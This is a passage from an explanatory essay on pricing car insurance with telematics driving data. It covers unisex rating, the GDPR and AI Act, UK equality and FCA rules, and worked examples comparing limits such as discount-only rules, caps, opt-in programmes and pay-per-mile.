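| Ordinary | 200 | 300 | €600 | €500 | €540 | €560 |
| Powerful | 400 | 100 | €700 | €600 | €680 | €660 |

If the insurer leaves sex out, it charges drivers of each type of car their average cost, and the price gap between the cars grows to €140. The car itself accounts for €100 of that, and the other €40 arises because most people who drive powerful cars are men.

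The last column uses a method from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor. The insurer first estimates its formula with sex included and finds that the car's own effect is €100. It then charges everybody the same average amount for sex, which is €60 here because six in ten customers are men. Both methods raise €610,000. A woman with a powerful car pays €20 less under the second method, but still more than her €600 cost, because equal premiums make women subsidise men in this example.

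Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, tried both methods on a German insurer's 2011 contracts for about 37,700 individual drivers. The men's cars averaged 84 kilowatts and the women's 68. For most ages, dropping sex gave nearly the same prices as the cleaner method, but the prices differed more for young and old drivers, especially young women. The data come from before the ban, so the result is a forecast of what insurers would do.

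The cleaner method predicts claims slightly less well, so insurers have little reason to adopt it voluntarily. It also requires them to record the trait they are not allowed to base prices on.

Driving data raise the same problem. If young men do more of the late-night driving, a night surcharge estimated without sex or age in the formula will include some of the extra cost of insuring young men, and the nurse driving home from her shift will pay part of it. The Pope and Sydnor method could reduce that part, though it can't remove differences that nobody has measured. It could also help show how much of a driving score reflects age, a question Boucher and Pigeon's study left open.

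### What happened to premiums

The British government expected the ban on pricing by sex to raise younger women's premiums by up to 25% and lower men's by 10%. Uswitch (2013), a price-comparison site, reported a rise of about 50% for newly qualified young women a month after the ban. But GoCompare, another comparison site, looked at seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013 and found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall. Only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9, according to Newcastle University (2016).

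The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because falling prices across the market hid some of the effect of the ban. A young woman whose premium rose by £9 while the average fell by £146 was about £155 worse off relative to the average customer. Neither study can separate the ban's effect from those of other changes that year.

The gap between what British men and women paid for car insurance widened after the ruling, surprising people who had expected it to close. Men paid £27 a year more than women before the ruling and £101 more within five years, according to WhichCar, an Australian motoring site. It attributes the change to insurers looking more closely at factors such as occupation and type of car.

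A wider gap doesn't show that insurers were breaking the law, because the ban requires the same price only for a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and the average man and woman differ in their cars, jobs and mileage. Insurers may also still use sex in calculations that don't affect an individual's price, such as how much money to hold in reserve. HM Treasury concluded in *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) that British insurers were highly unlikely to be pricing by sex, but it relied mainly on interviews with the industry and admitted that data were scarce.

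The Treasury review also cites the large-scale growth of telematics as an example of insurers finding new ways to measure risk since the ban. It doesn't show that the ban caused the growth, but an insurer that can't charge a nineteen-year-old man more for being male has a stronger reason to find out how he drives. That would suit supporters of the control version, as long as the new measures aren't just proxies for sex.

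### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to Ruth than Test-Achats, although it doesn't regulate prices. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can insist on a human review and contest the decision.

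Whether a premium counts as a significant effect probably depends on its size. European data protection regulators have given prohibitively high prices as an example. A 20% surcharge may not qualify, but a 300% surcharge that forces somebody to stop driving almost certainly would.

Two judgments about credit scores make these rights more useful to drivers. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a telematics supplier whose score largely determines the price, and the supplier then couldn't refer the customer to the insurer for an answer.

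In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A formula alone isn't enough. The court suggested that a company might show how different personal data would have changed the result. For Omar, that could mean learning that his premium would be $300 instead of $1,000 if he braked gently. If a company claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. AB 311 would have kept much of the same information from Californian customers.

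Human review can help Ruth only if the insurer lets reviewers allow for city traffic. Otherwise, an employee who checks her file will find that she did brake hard and that the formula does add $200, and will confirm the price.

Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has let people who use connected products such as cars have the data they generate sent to a company of their choice. A driver could use it to take a driving record to a rival insurer. The driver would start this transfer, which is nearly the reverse of what GM allegedly did. Portable records might in time answer one complaint about scores in California, that one company's score may be useless to another.

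### The AI Act leaves car insurance off its list

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it lists as high-risk. The list, in Annex III, includes AI used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car insurance. An insurer that prices health cover with a listed system will have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs and arrange human oversight, but the same insurer can use a similar model to charge drivers for hard braking without any of those duties.

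The EU AI Act's preamble justifies covering life and health insurance partly by the risk of financial exclusion and discrimination. Much of that reasoning applies to car insurance too, since drivers have to buy it, but a surcharge for speeding is easier to avoid than one for a heart condition. The Commission can add uses to the Act's high-risk list, so car insurance could be covered later. For now, GDPR and equality law are the main protections in car insurance.

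### Which traits British insurers may use

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses to discriminate against customers by traits such as race, sex, age and disability, but makes exceptions for insurers. An insurer may charge by age if it relies on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source it can reasonably trust. The same rule applies to disability, but the insurer's treatment of the customer must also be reasonable. There is no exception for race. Regulations in 2012 removed the exception for sex from new contracts to comply with the Test-Achats ruling, and that change stayed in the Act when Britain left the EU.

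A British insurer may charge a nineteen-year-old man more because other nineteen-year-olds crash, but not because other men do, though he controls neither his age nor his sex. This distinction is hard to reconcile with any version of the objection to pricing by other drivers' accidents.

Braking hard and driving at night aren't protected traits, so charging for them can breach the Equality Act 2010 only through indirect discrimination. If a score put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the insurer would have to show that it was a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Predicting claims accurately is very likely a legitimate aim. A claimant has a better chance of contesting proportionality, because an insurer that could have separated city driving from tailgating at little cost had a less harmful way to reach the same accuracy. Shift work isn't a protected trait either,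 so shift workers would have to show that they overlap with a protected group.

British data protection law still resembles the EU's, but under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies no longer need one of the three grounds to make automated decisions that don't involve especially sensitive information, such as health data. Customers can still contest a significant decision and have a person review it.

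### The Financial Conduct Authority and fair value

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British insurers treat their customers. Unlike California's commissioner, it doesn't approve car insurance rates in advance, but since January 2022 it has barred insurers from quoting a renewing home or motor customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. Before that, many companies raised loyal customers' prices year after year, and some used models to predict who wouldn't shop around.

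Under that older practice, as with a driving score, an insurer could charge Ruth more because of how similar customers had behaved, in this case by staying with their insurer when their prices went up. The FCA ended the surcharge because it objected to prices rising without a rise in expected claims. It did not object in general to predictions based on other people's behaviour. If Ruth's premium goes from £1,000 to £1,200 because of her braking, the renewal rule isn't aimed at that increase.

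The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also requires a firm's prices to be reasonable in relation to the benefits customers get. Firms may charge groups of customers differently, but they must monitor whether any group gets worse results than the rest.

How much this helps depends on how finely an insurer divides its customers. Leaving out expenses, Ruth's class as a whole gets back in claims what it pays in premiums, so an insurer that looks only at the class will see nothing wrong. The FCA could reasonably expect an insurer that holds the trip records to check whether the city drivers' premiums are covering the tailgaters' claims.

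### The rules and the three versions of the objection

| Rule | What it does | Others' conduct | Driver's own record | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American "unfairly discriminatory" standard | Makes price differences follow expected costs | Rejects it | Lets insurers use the record, doesn't require it | No effect |
| Colorado's rule on loss data | Limits whose accidents count, by state | Favours accidents in Colorado, still other people's | No effect | No effect |
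| Colorado's algorithm law | Requires documentation and explanations; racial testing for car insurers awaits rules | Limits unexplained burdens on listed groups | No effect | Helps drivers learn what to change |
| GM order | Governs how one carmaker obtains and shares data | No effect | No effect | Drivers can refuse to share, but not dispute the price |
| Texas's suit against Allstate and Arity | Would govern how data are obtained; undecided | No effect | No effect | Could end secret scoring |
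| Test-Achats | Removes sex from individual prices | Accepts it for sex only | No effect | Removes one trait that drivers can't change |
| GDPR | Requires explanations and human review of significant automated decisions | No effect | No effect | Can show drivers how to lower the price |
| EU AI Act | Places no high-risk duties on car insurance pricing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Equality Act | Limits inputs, with exceptions for age and disability | Accepts it for sex and race, not age | No effect | Inconsistent: allows age, bars sex |
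| FCA rules | Ban higher prices for renewing; require fair value | Stop charges for other customers' loyalty | No effect | No effect |

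## Choosing limits on driving-data prices

A regulator who finds a driving-data price unfair can limit it without banning it, and insurers can adopt the same limits voluntarily. A limit that doesn't prevent accidents only changes which drivers pay for them.

| Limit | Version of the objection it answers | Who pays for it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts only | Own record, but only in appearance | Everyone who doesn't get the discount | New York; Ontario until 2020; some American insurers by choice |
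| Cap on the score's effect | None fully; shrinks the charge under all three | Low-risk drivers | Quebec's Mobiliz programme, within wide limits |
| Opt-in | Control, since drivers can refuse | Drivers who refuse | Most telematics programmes |
| Only behaviours drivers control | Control | Drivers who never paid the dropped surcharge | Proposed in California's AB 311 |
| Published weights | Control, since drivers learn what to change | Insurers that invested in a formula | Tesla, by choice |
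| Right to contest a score | Control, where the data are wrong | All customers, through handling costs | Many insurers' apps; a Maryland bill would require it |
| Pay-per-mile | Control, except for necessary trips | People who drive a lot | California, Ontario and elsewhere |
| Pooled price | All three, as complaints about the surcharge | Low-risk drivers | Some health insurance; in car insurance, only for single traits such as sex |

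### Discounts only

New York's regulator doesn't let insurers use driving data to raise a premium or refuse a renewal, according to Heller and DeLong. The Canadian province of Ontario had a similar rule in its 2016 guidance, which barred surcharges and cancellations because the programmes were new and nobody could be sure how reliable the data were (LowestRates.ca). A discount-only rule seems to protect a driver like Ruth, who has fifteen clean years, because her insurer can't add a surcharge based on her driving data.

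The insurer still has to pay the claims, though. In the example of 10,000 drivers, 500 claims cost $5 million a year and the pooled price is $500. Suppose the insurer charges the 5,000 gentle brakers 60% of its standard rate, s, and surcharges nobody:

5,000 × 0.6s + 5,000 × s = $5,000,000, so s = $625

The gentle brakers pay $375, and everybody else pays $625. Half the insurer's customers now pay $125 more than the pooled price, though the insurer calls this a discount. The 3,000 drivers in the middle braking class cost $500 each but pay $625, while the 2,000 frequent hard brakers pay $375 less than they cost. The rule therefore protects the riskiest drivers, partly at the expense of average ones.

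A discount could pay for itself if it made people drive more safely. If the insurer kept the standard rate at $500 and charged gentle brakers $300, it would collect $4 million, so claims would have to fall by a fifth, or $1 million. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) estimated a 30% fall among monitored drivers. That would be more than enough if every customer accepted monitoring, but if only the gentle brakers did, it would save $450,000.

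*Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* gives a more optimistic estimate. It simulates an insurer that keeps premiums fixed and pays drivers rewards for improving. The combined cost of claims and rewards falls from $12.44 million to an average of $9.48 million a year. But the researchers chose how strongly the simulated drivers respond to rewards, and a stronger response lowered the cost to $8.57 million. The simulation therefore shows that rewards can pay for themselves, but doesn't establish that they do in practice.

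In November 2020, Ontario dropped its rule that insurers could use driving data only to discount the traditional price, which the IBC, the Canadian insurers' association, had complained about. The regulator, FSRA, now allows insurers to charge more for risky driving, and people in the industry expected this to attract more insurers (Meckbach (2021)). More than five years later, only 16% of 14,675 Ontario drivers surveyed had a policy priced from driving data (Gambrill (2026), *Drivers are more aware of usage-based insurance, but take-up remains sluggish*). Without a comparable figure from before 2020, it is unclear whether the change increased take-up.

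Some American insurers say they only give discounts, while others raise premiums for poor scores. Consumer Federation of America (2025) puts American Family, Farmers, Nationwide, State Farm and USAA in the first group, and Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers in the second. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since a driver who loses a $100 discount pays $100 more. Maryland Insurance Administration's *Notice Requirements for Premium Increases* likewise requires insurers to consider lost discounts as well as surcharges when they notify customers of an increase.

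### Capping the score

A cap limits how far the score can move a price. If the insurer in the example may go only 20% above or below its standard rate, that rate has to be $532 to cover all claims. Gentle brakers then pay $426, the middle group $532 and frequent hard brakers $638. The hard brakers pay $362 less than their claims cost, but they can still save more than $200 a year by braking gently.

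A cap does not fully answer any version of the objection, since Ruth would still pay more because of other people's claims. But it limits how much a wrong score can raise her price. That makes it useful for a measure like hard braking, which predicted claims much less well in the Belgian study's test year than in the years used to fit the model. A regulator could set a tighter cap for braking than for mileage.

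The limits in use can be wide. Quebec's Mobiliz programme could lower a premium by up to 25% or raise it by up to 100%, and it added a surcharge for driving 18 km/h over the speed limit (Canadian Underwriter's *Savings Grace*). A customer with a $1,000 premium could therefore pay from $750 to $2,000.

Ontario's cap applies to price changes rather than to the score. The regulator, FSRA, encourages insurers to limit large increases but doesn't let them hold back decreases, according to its *Helping consumers get access auto insurance rates are fair and reasonable*. Insurers therefore can't cover the cost of the cap by keeping part of the reductions due to other customers.

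### Opt-in, and what it costs to refuse

Since 2020 Maryland has barred insurers from requiring customers to join a monitoring programme as a condition of cover, with a few exceptions. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) found that, among the 16 surveyed insurers that had a programme, 13.2% of policies were enrolled in 2023, up from 9.5% in 2021.

Opt-in tracking can raise prices for people who would rather not have an insurer track them. Suppose all 5,000 gentle brakers enrol and get their class price of $300. The 5,000 drivers who remain make 350 claims, so their average price rises from $500 to $700. They pay $200 more a year even though the insurer hasn't added a surcharge for refusing. A gentle braker who stayed out for privacy would also pay $700, despite costing the insurer $300 on average.

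The prices in the example under each rule are:

| Rule | Rarely brake hard | In the middle | Often brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled price | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Separate class prices | $300 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 40% discount, no surcharges | $375 | $625 | $625 |
| Score capped at 20% either way | $426 | $532 | $638 |
| Opt-in, and only the gentle brakers join | $300 | $700 | $700 |

Banning penalties for drivers who refuse tracking wouldn't solve this. If the insurer had to keep the untracked price at $500, it would need $500 from each tracked driver too. It could give them a discount only if claims fell or it accepted less profit.

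The effect is much smaller when few people enroll. If 1,300 of the 10,000 joined, roughly Maryland's share, and all of them were gentle brakers, the price for everybody else would rise only to $530. Similarly, in Jin and Vasserman's model of the American market, drivers are so reluctant to join that the insurer has to offer large discounts, and this reluctance keeps the unmonitored group from shrinking to a few drivers who are expensive to insure. Progressive said around 2016 that 80% of its customers could benefit from Snapshot but only about 25% took part. If monitoring becomes normal, low enrollment will no longer hold down prices for people who refuse.

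In the Maryland survey, 31% of customers had lower prices and 24% had higher ones. These figures cover only the telematics part of the price, so some customers counted as paying more may have paid less overall. The 45% with no change include people whose first renewal came after the end of the year. The survey also leaves out drivers who quit during the year. If drivers with bad scores were the most likely to quit, the true share of increases is higher.

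A few companies sell only monitored policies. Their trade association, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), says customers who don't want one can go to another insurer. This is a fair answer while most insurers still sell ordinary policies. But if all the gentle brakers move to the monitoring companies, the ordinary insurers' average price rises, as it does in the example.

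### Charging only for what drivers control, or only for miles

An insurer could drop every measure that drivers can't reasonably change, but that might remove most of them. *From Explaining to Enabling* uses nine factors in its model of the artificial Canadian portfolio and treats only three as things a driver can act on: rush-hour driving, extreme acceleration and extreme braking. A driver could follow all its advice and still pay for the other six. Including rush-hour driving is also debatable, because a teacher, for example, can't easily avoid it.

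Dropping a surcharge spreads its cost across all drivers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 drivers each pay $200 extra for night driving, ending the charge adds $20 to everybody's premium. A nurse on night shifts then saves $180, and so does somebody who drives home from parties. Another reason to consider dropping the charge is that it may fall more heavily on Black and Latino workers, who are more likely to have jobs with late or very early hours (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

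A 2019 American survey offers some support for this limit. Flückiger and Schanz (2022), in *Responsible Use of Data in the Digital Age*, report that 1,095 people rated, from 1 to 5, how fair it is to use different kinds of data in car insurance decisions. Accident history scored 4.1 and speeding tickets 4.0. Hard braking and sharp turning scored 3.2, while the time and place of driving scored 2.6, the same as ZIP code. Respondents seem to have agreed with Ruth that a driver's record is a better basis for a price than her braking, and with the nurse that her hours are a worse basis than either.

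Pay-per-mile pricing is simpler. CAA Insurance in Ontario charges a base rate plus a charge for distance, and says someone who drives 6,000 kilometres a year can save up to 25%. In the example, an insurer might collect half of the $500 average as a fixed charge and the rest by the mile. If customers average 10,000 miles, the rate is 2.5 cents a mile. Someone who drives 4,000 miles then pays $350, and someone who drives 20,000 pays $750.

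People with long commutes pay more under this limit, though distance is the best-supported measure. An odometer reading is enough to check it, so the insurer doesn't need to know when, where or how anybody drives. However, a driver who speeds pays the same per mile as one who doesn't. Pay-per-mile is therefore a good choice for a regulator who worries most about privacy and doubtful scores, but a poor one if the main goal is safer driving.

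### What the Consumer Federation wants

Heller and DeLong set out the most complete set of limits in their 2021 paper for the Consumer Federation of America. The Federation accepts pricing from driving data, and so from other people's claims, provided that:

- Insurers justify each measured behaviour separately, with evidence that it predicts claims and an explanation of why it would cause them.
- The public can see how the algorithm works, including every input and its weight, in plain language.
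- Insurers test whether the score leads to higher prices or less access for groups such as racial minorities, and act to remove any such effect. This is called disparate-impact testing.
- States supervise the suppliers that build scores, as they already supervise organisations that supply insurers with shared claims statistics.
- Companies use driving data only to assess risk, and never sell them.
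- Customers can get cover without joining, and a discount has to reward safe driving rather than mere enrolment. Allstate was giving 3% just for joining.
- Customers get a yearly account of what the insurer collected and how it affected the price.

Disparate-impact testing matters most when an insurer can choose between models. New York's regulator has told insurers that if they find their use of outside data or AI disproportionately affects a protected group, they should look for a less discriminatory alternative (Consumer Reports). Suppose a score that includes night driving reduces prediction error by 1.5% and adds $60 to one ethnic group's average annual premium, while the same score without night driving reduces error by 1.4% and adds $20. The insurer would have to justify charging that group an average of $40 more a year for a 0.1-percentage-point greater reduction in error.

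The Federation also wants insurers to update scores regularly, and there is good evidence for this. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, a summary of Jin and Vasserman's work, the 30% improvement they found is the difference between customers' claims during monitoring and afterwards, so it didn't last. Yet many Maryland insurers keep a customer's score unchanged unless the customer asks to be monitored again. Constant monitoring would fix this but increase surveillance, so the Federation's safety and privacy aims conflict.

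### The insurers' answer on secrets and cost

Insurers say publishing weights would give away their main asset. Insurance Business' *Telematics policy draft faces pushback* quotes an APCIA official who called the formulas and weights "closely guarded trade secrets". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed a Maryland bill that would have made rating formulas public, arguing that the market regulates insurance prices best.

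The strongest evidence on the insurers' side is another result from Jin and Vasserman's model. In the model, an insurer that had to make its monitoring data public would monitor fewer drivers, and customers would be worse off. Rivals could presumably use the data to find its safest customers without paying for the monitoring. But this result is about publishing driving records, not weights, and a rival that knew how much a hard stop adds to the price still wouldn't know how often Ruth brakes hard.

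An insurer that published its weights would still lose part of what it spent on developing the formula. Tesla's example is weaker than it looks because Tesla collects data from its own cars, an advantage no rival can copy. A company whose only advantage is a better formula could lose more by publishing its weights.

Some states let regulators see telematics details that the public can't. Washington takes two filings from each insurer, a public one without those details and a confidential one that includes them. Regulators can then check the scoring weights, but drivers still don't know what to change in their driving. In New York, a bill introduced in March 2026 would require insurers to disclose publicly how their scoring works and suppliers to file their models with the state (Insurance Business' *New York bill would force insurers to reveal telematics pricing secrets*).

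An insurer could also tell each customer how much each behaviour added to the price, without publishing the formula. Maryland's draft notice rule required only a list of the behaviours that contributed to an increase. Percentages in such notices can be confusing. In an example from APCIA's *Clarification of Requirements for Insurers' Use of Telematics Programs* (2025), a premium rises from $900 to $1,100, and $100 of that comes from driving data. An insurer could truthfully describe the $100 as 11.1% of the old premium or as 57.1% of the part of the increase that requires a notice. Stating the amount in dollars would avoid the confusion.

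Insurers also complain about cost. Some told APCIA that Maryland's notice rule could increase the number of notices by 33%. In *NAMIC Opposition to SB 351*, a letter for another insurers' association, Rotunno (2026) argues that a process for appealing driving data would raise premiums for all policyholders, but gives no figure. If 300 of the 10,000 customers appealed each year and each appeal took $100 of staff time, the annual cost would be $3 per customer. Small companies would pay more per customer because they would spread the cost of building the same appeals system over fewer people.

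Many insurers' apps already let customers correct the record of a trip they took as a passenger, but often only within a few days. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) told legislators that it receives many complaints from people who don't understand or accept how their driving changed their premium. Maryland's Senate Bill 351 would require every insurer to set up a process for correcting data. The state's Senate passed it 30 to 13 in March 2026, and LegiScan's *MD SB351* (2026) lists it as pending in a House committee.

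A right to correct data would help a passenger whose texts the app recorded as the driver's, but not Ruth, who did brake hard. She would need a right to challenge what the insurer concluded from her braking, for example by showing that other drivers on her route brake hard nearly as often. Maryland's regulator thinks customers should be able to dispute both the data and their effect on premiums.

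### Whether finer pricing weakens risk-sharing

A pooled price removes the dispute over scores, and some people fear that driving data are moving insurance away from pooling. Cevolini and Esposito (2025), in *Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?*, use three kinds of solidarity described by Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko. In chance solidarity, which is mostly what car insurance offers, people pay according to their risk and share only the cost of bad luck. In risk solidarity, everyone pays the same, as in social security and some health insurance, so low-risk people subsidise high-risk ones. In income solidarity, richer people also pay more.

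They worry that monitoring makes people think of accidents as the fault of individuals. A driver who has followed the app's advice all year may resent sharing costs with drivers who ignored it. They also fear that insurance, which lets people take useful risks, will start to discourage those risks. Progressive, for example, has advised Snapshot customers to drive less overall.

The worry has some basis, because an insurer that keeps broad classes loses its lowest-risk drivers to rivals with finer ones. Flückiger and Schanz wrote their paper for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance chief executives, and even they accept that riskier customers may no longer be able to afford cover. They add that smaller pools make prices less stable. A class of 20 drivers who average 0.1 claims a year each would have no claims in about one year in seven and four or more in another one in seven.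 An insurer could steady the price by giving that class's own claims less weight, but it would then be charging the class partly for accidents outside it.

The British public also seems to favour finer pricing. In a survey that Flückiger and Schanz cite, 64% said people should pay exactly according to their risk even if some couldn't afford insurance, while 36% preferred to spread the cost. Many of the 64% may have assumed they were low-risk, and the survey doesn't show that monitoring changed anybody's mind.

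The example of 10,000 drivers is also good evidence against the worry. About 98.6% of the variation in claims is luck within the three classes, and the insurer pools that luck whatever it charges each class. Finer pricing ends subsidies from low-risk to high-risk drivers, but drivers still share the cost of bad luck, which is the main reason people buy insurance.

So far the change in practice has also been modest. In 20 interviews with people in the industry between 2020 and 2024, Cevolini and Esposito found that insurers still calculated premiums by traditional methods and used scores only for rewards, an approach one software provider called "all carrot and no stick". That isn't true of car insurance everywhere, since scores raised prices for nearly a quarter of enrolled policies in Maryland. Jin and Vasserman's finding that the unmonitored group remained stable is stronger evidence, but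 it depends on most drivers staying out of monitoring.

Losing risk-sharing therefore hurts mainly high-risk drivers, and how much it matters depends on why their risk is high. Moving from the pooled price to class prices doubles Omar's premium from $500 to $1,000. If he follows other cars too closely, he can reverse most of the increase by leaving more room. But if his job takes him through heavy traffic every day, he may have no way to lower his premium, and a cap or a partly pooled price would protect him better than driving advice from an app.
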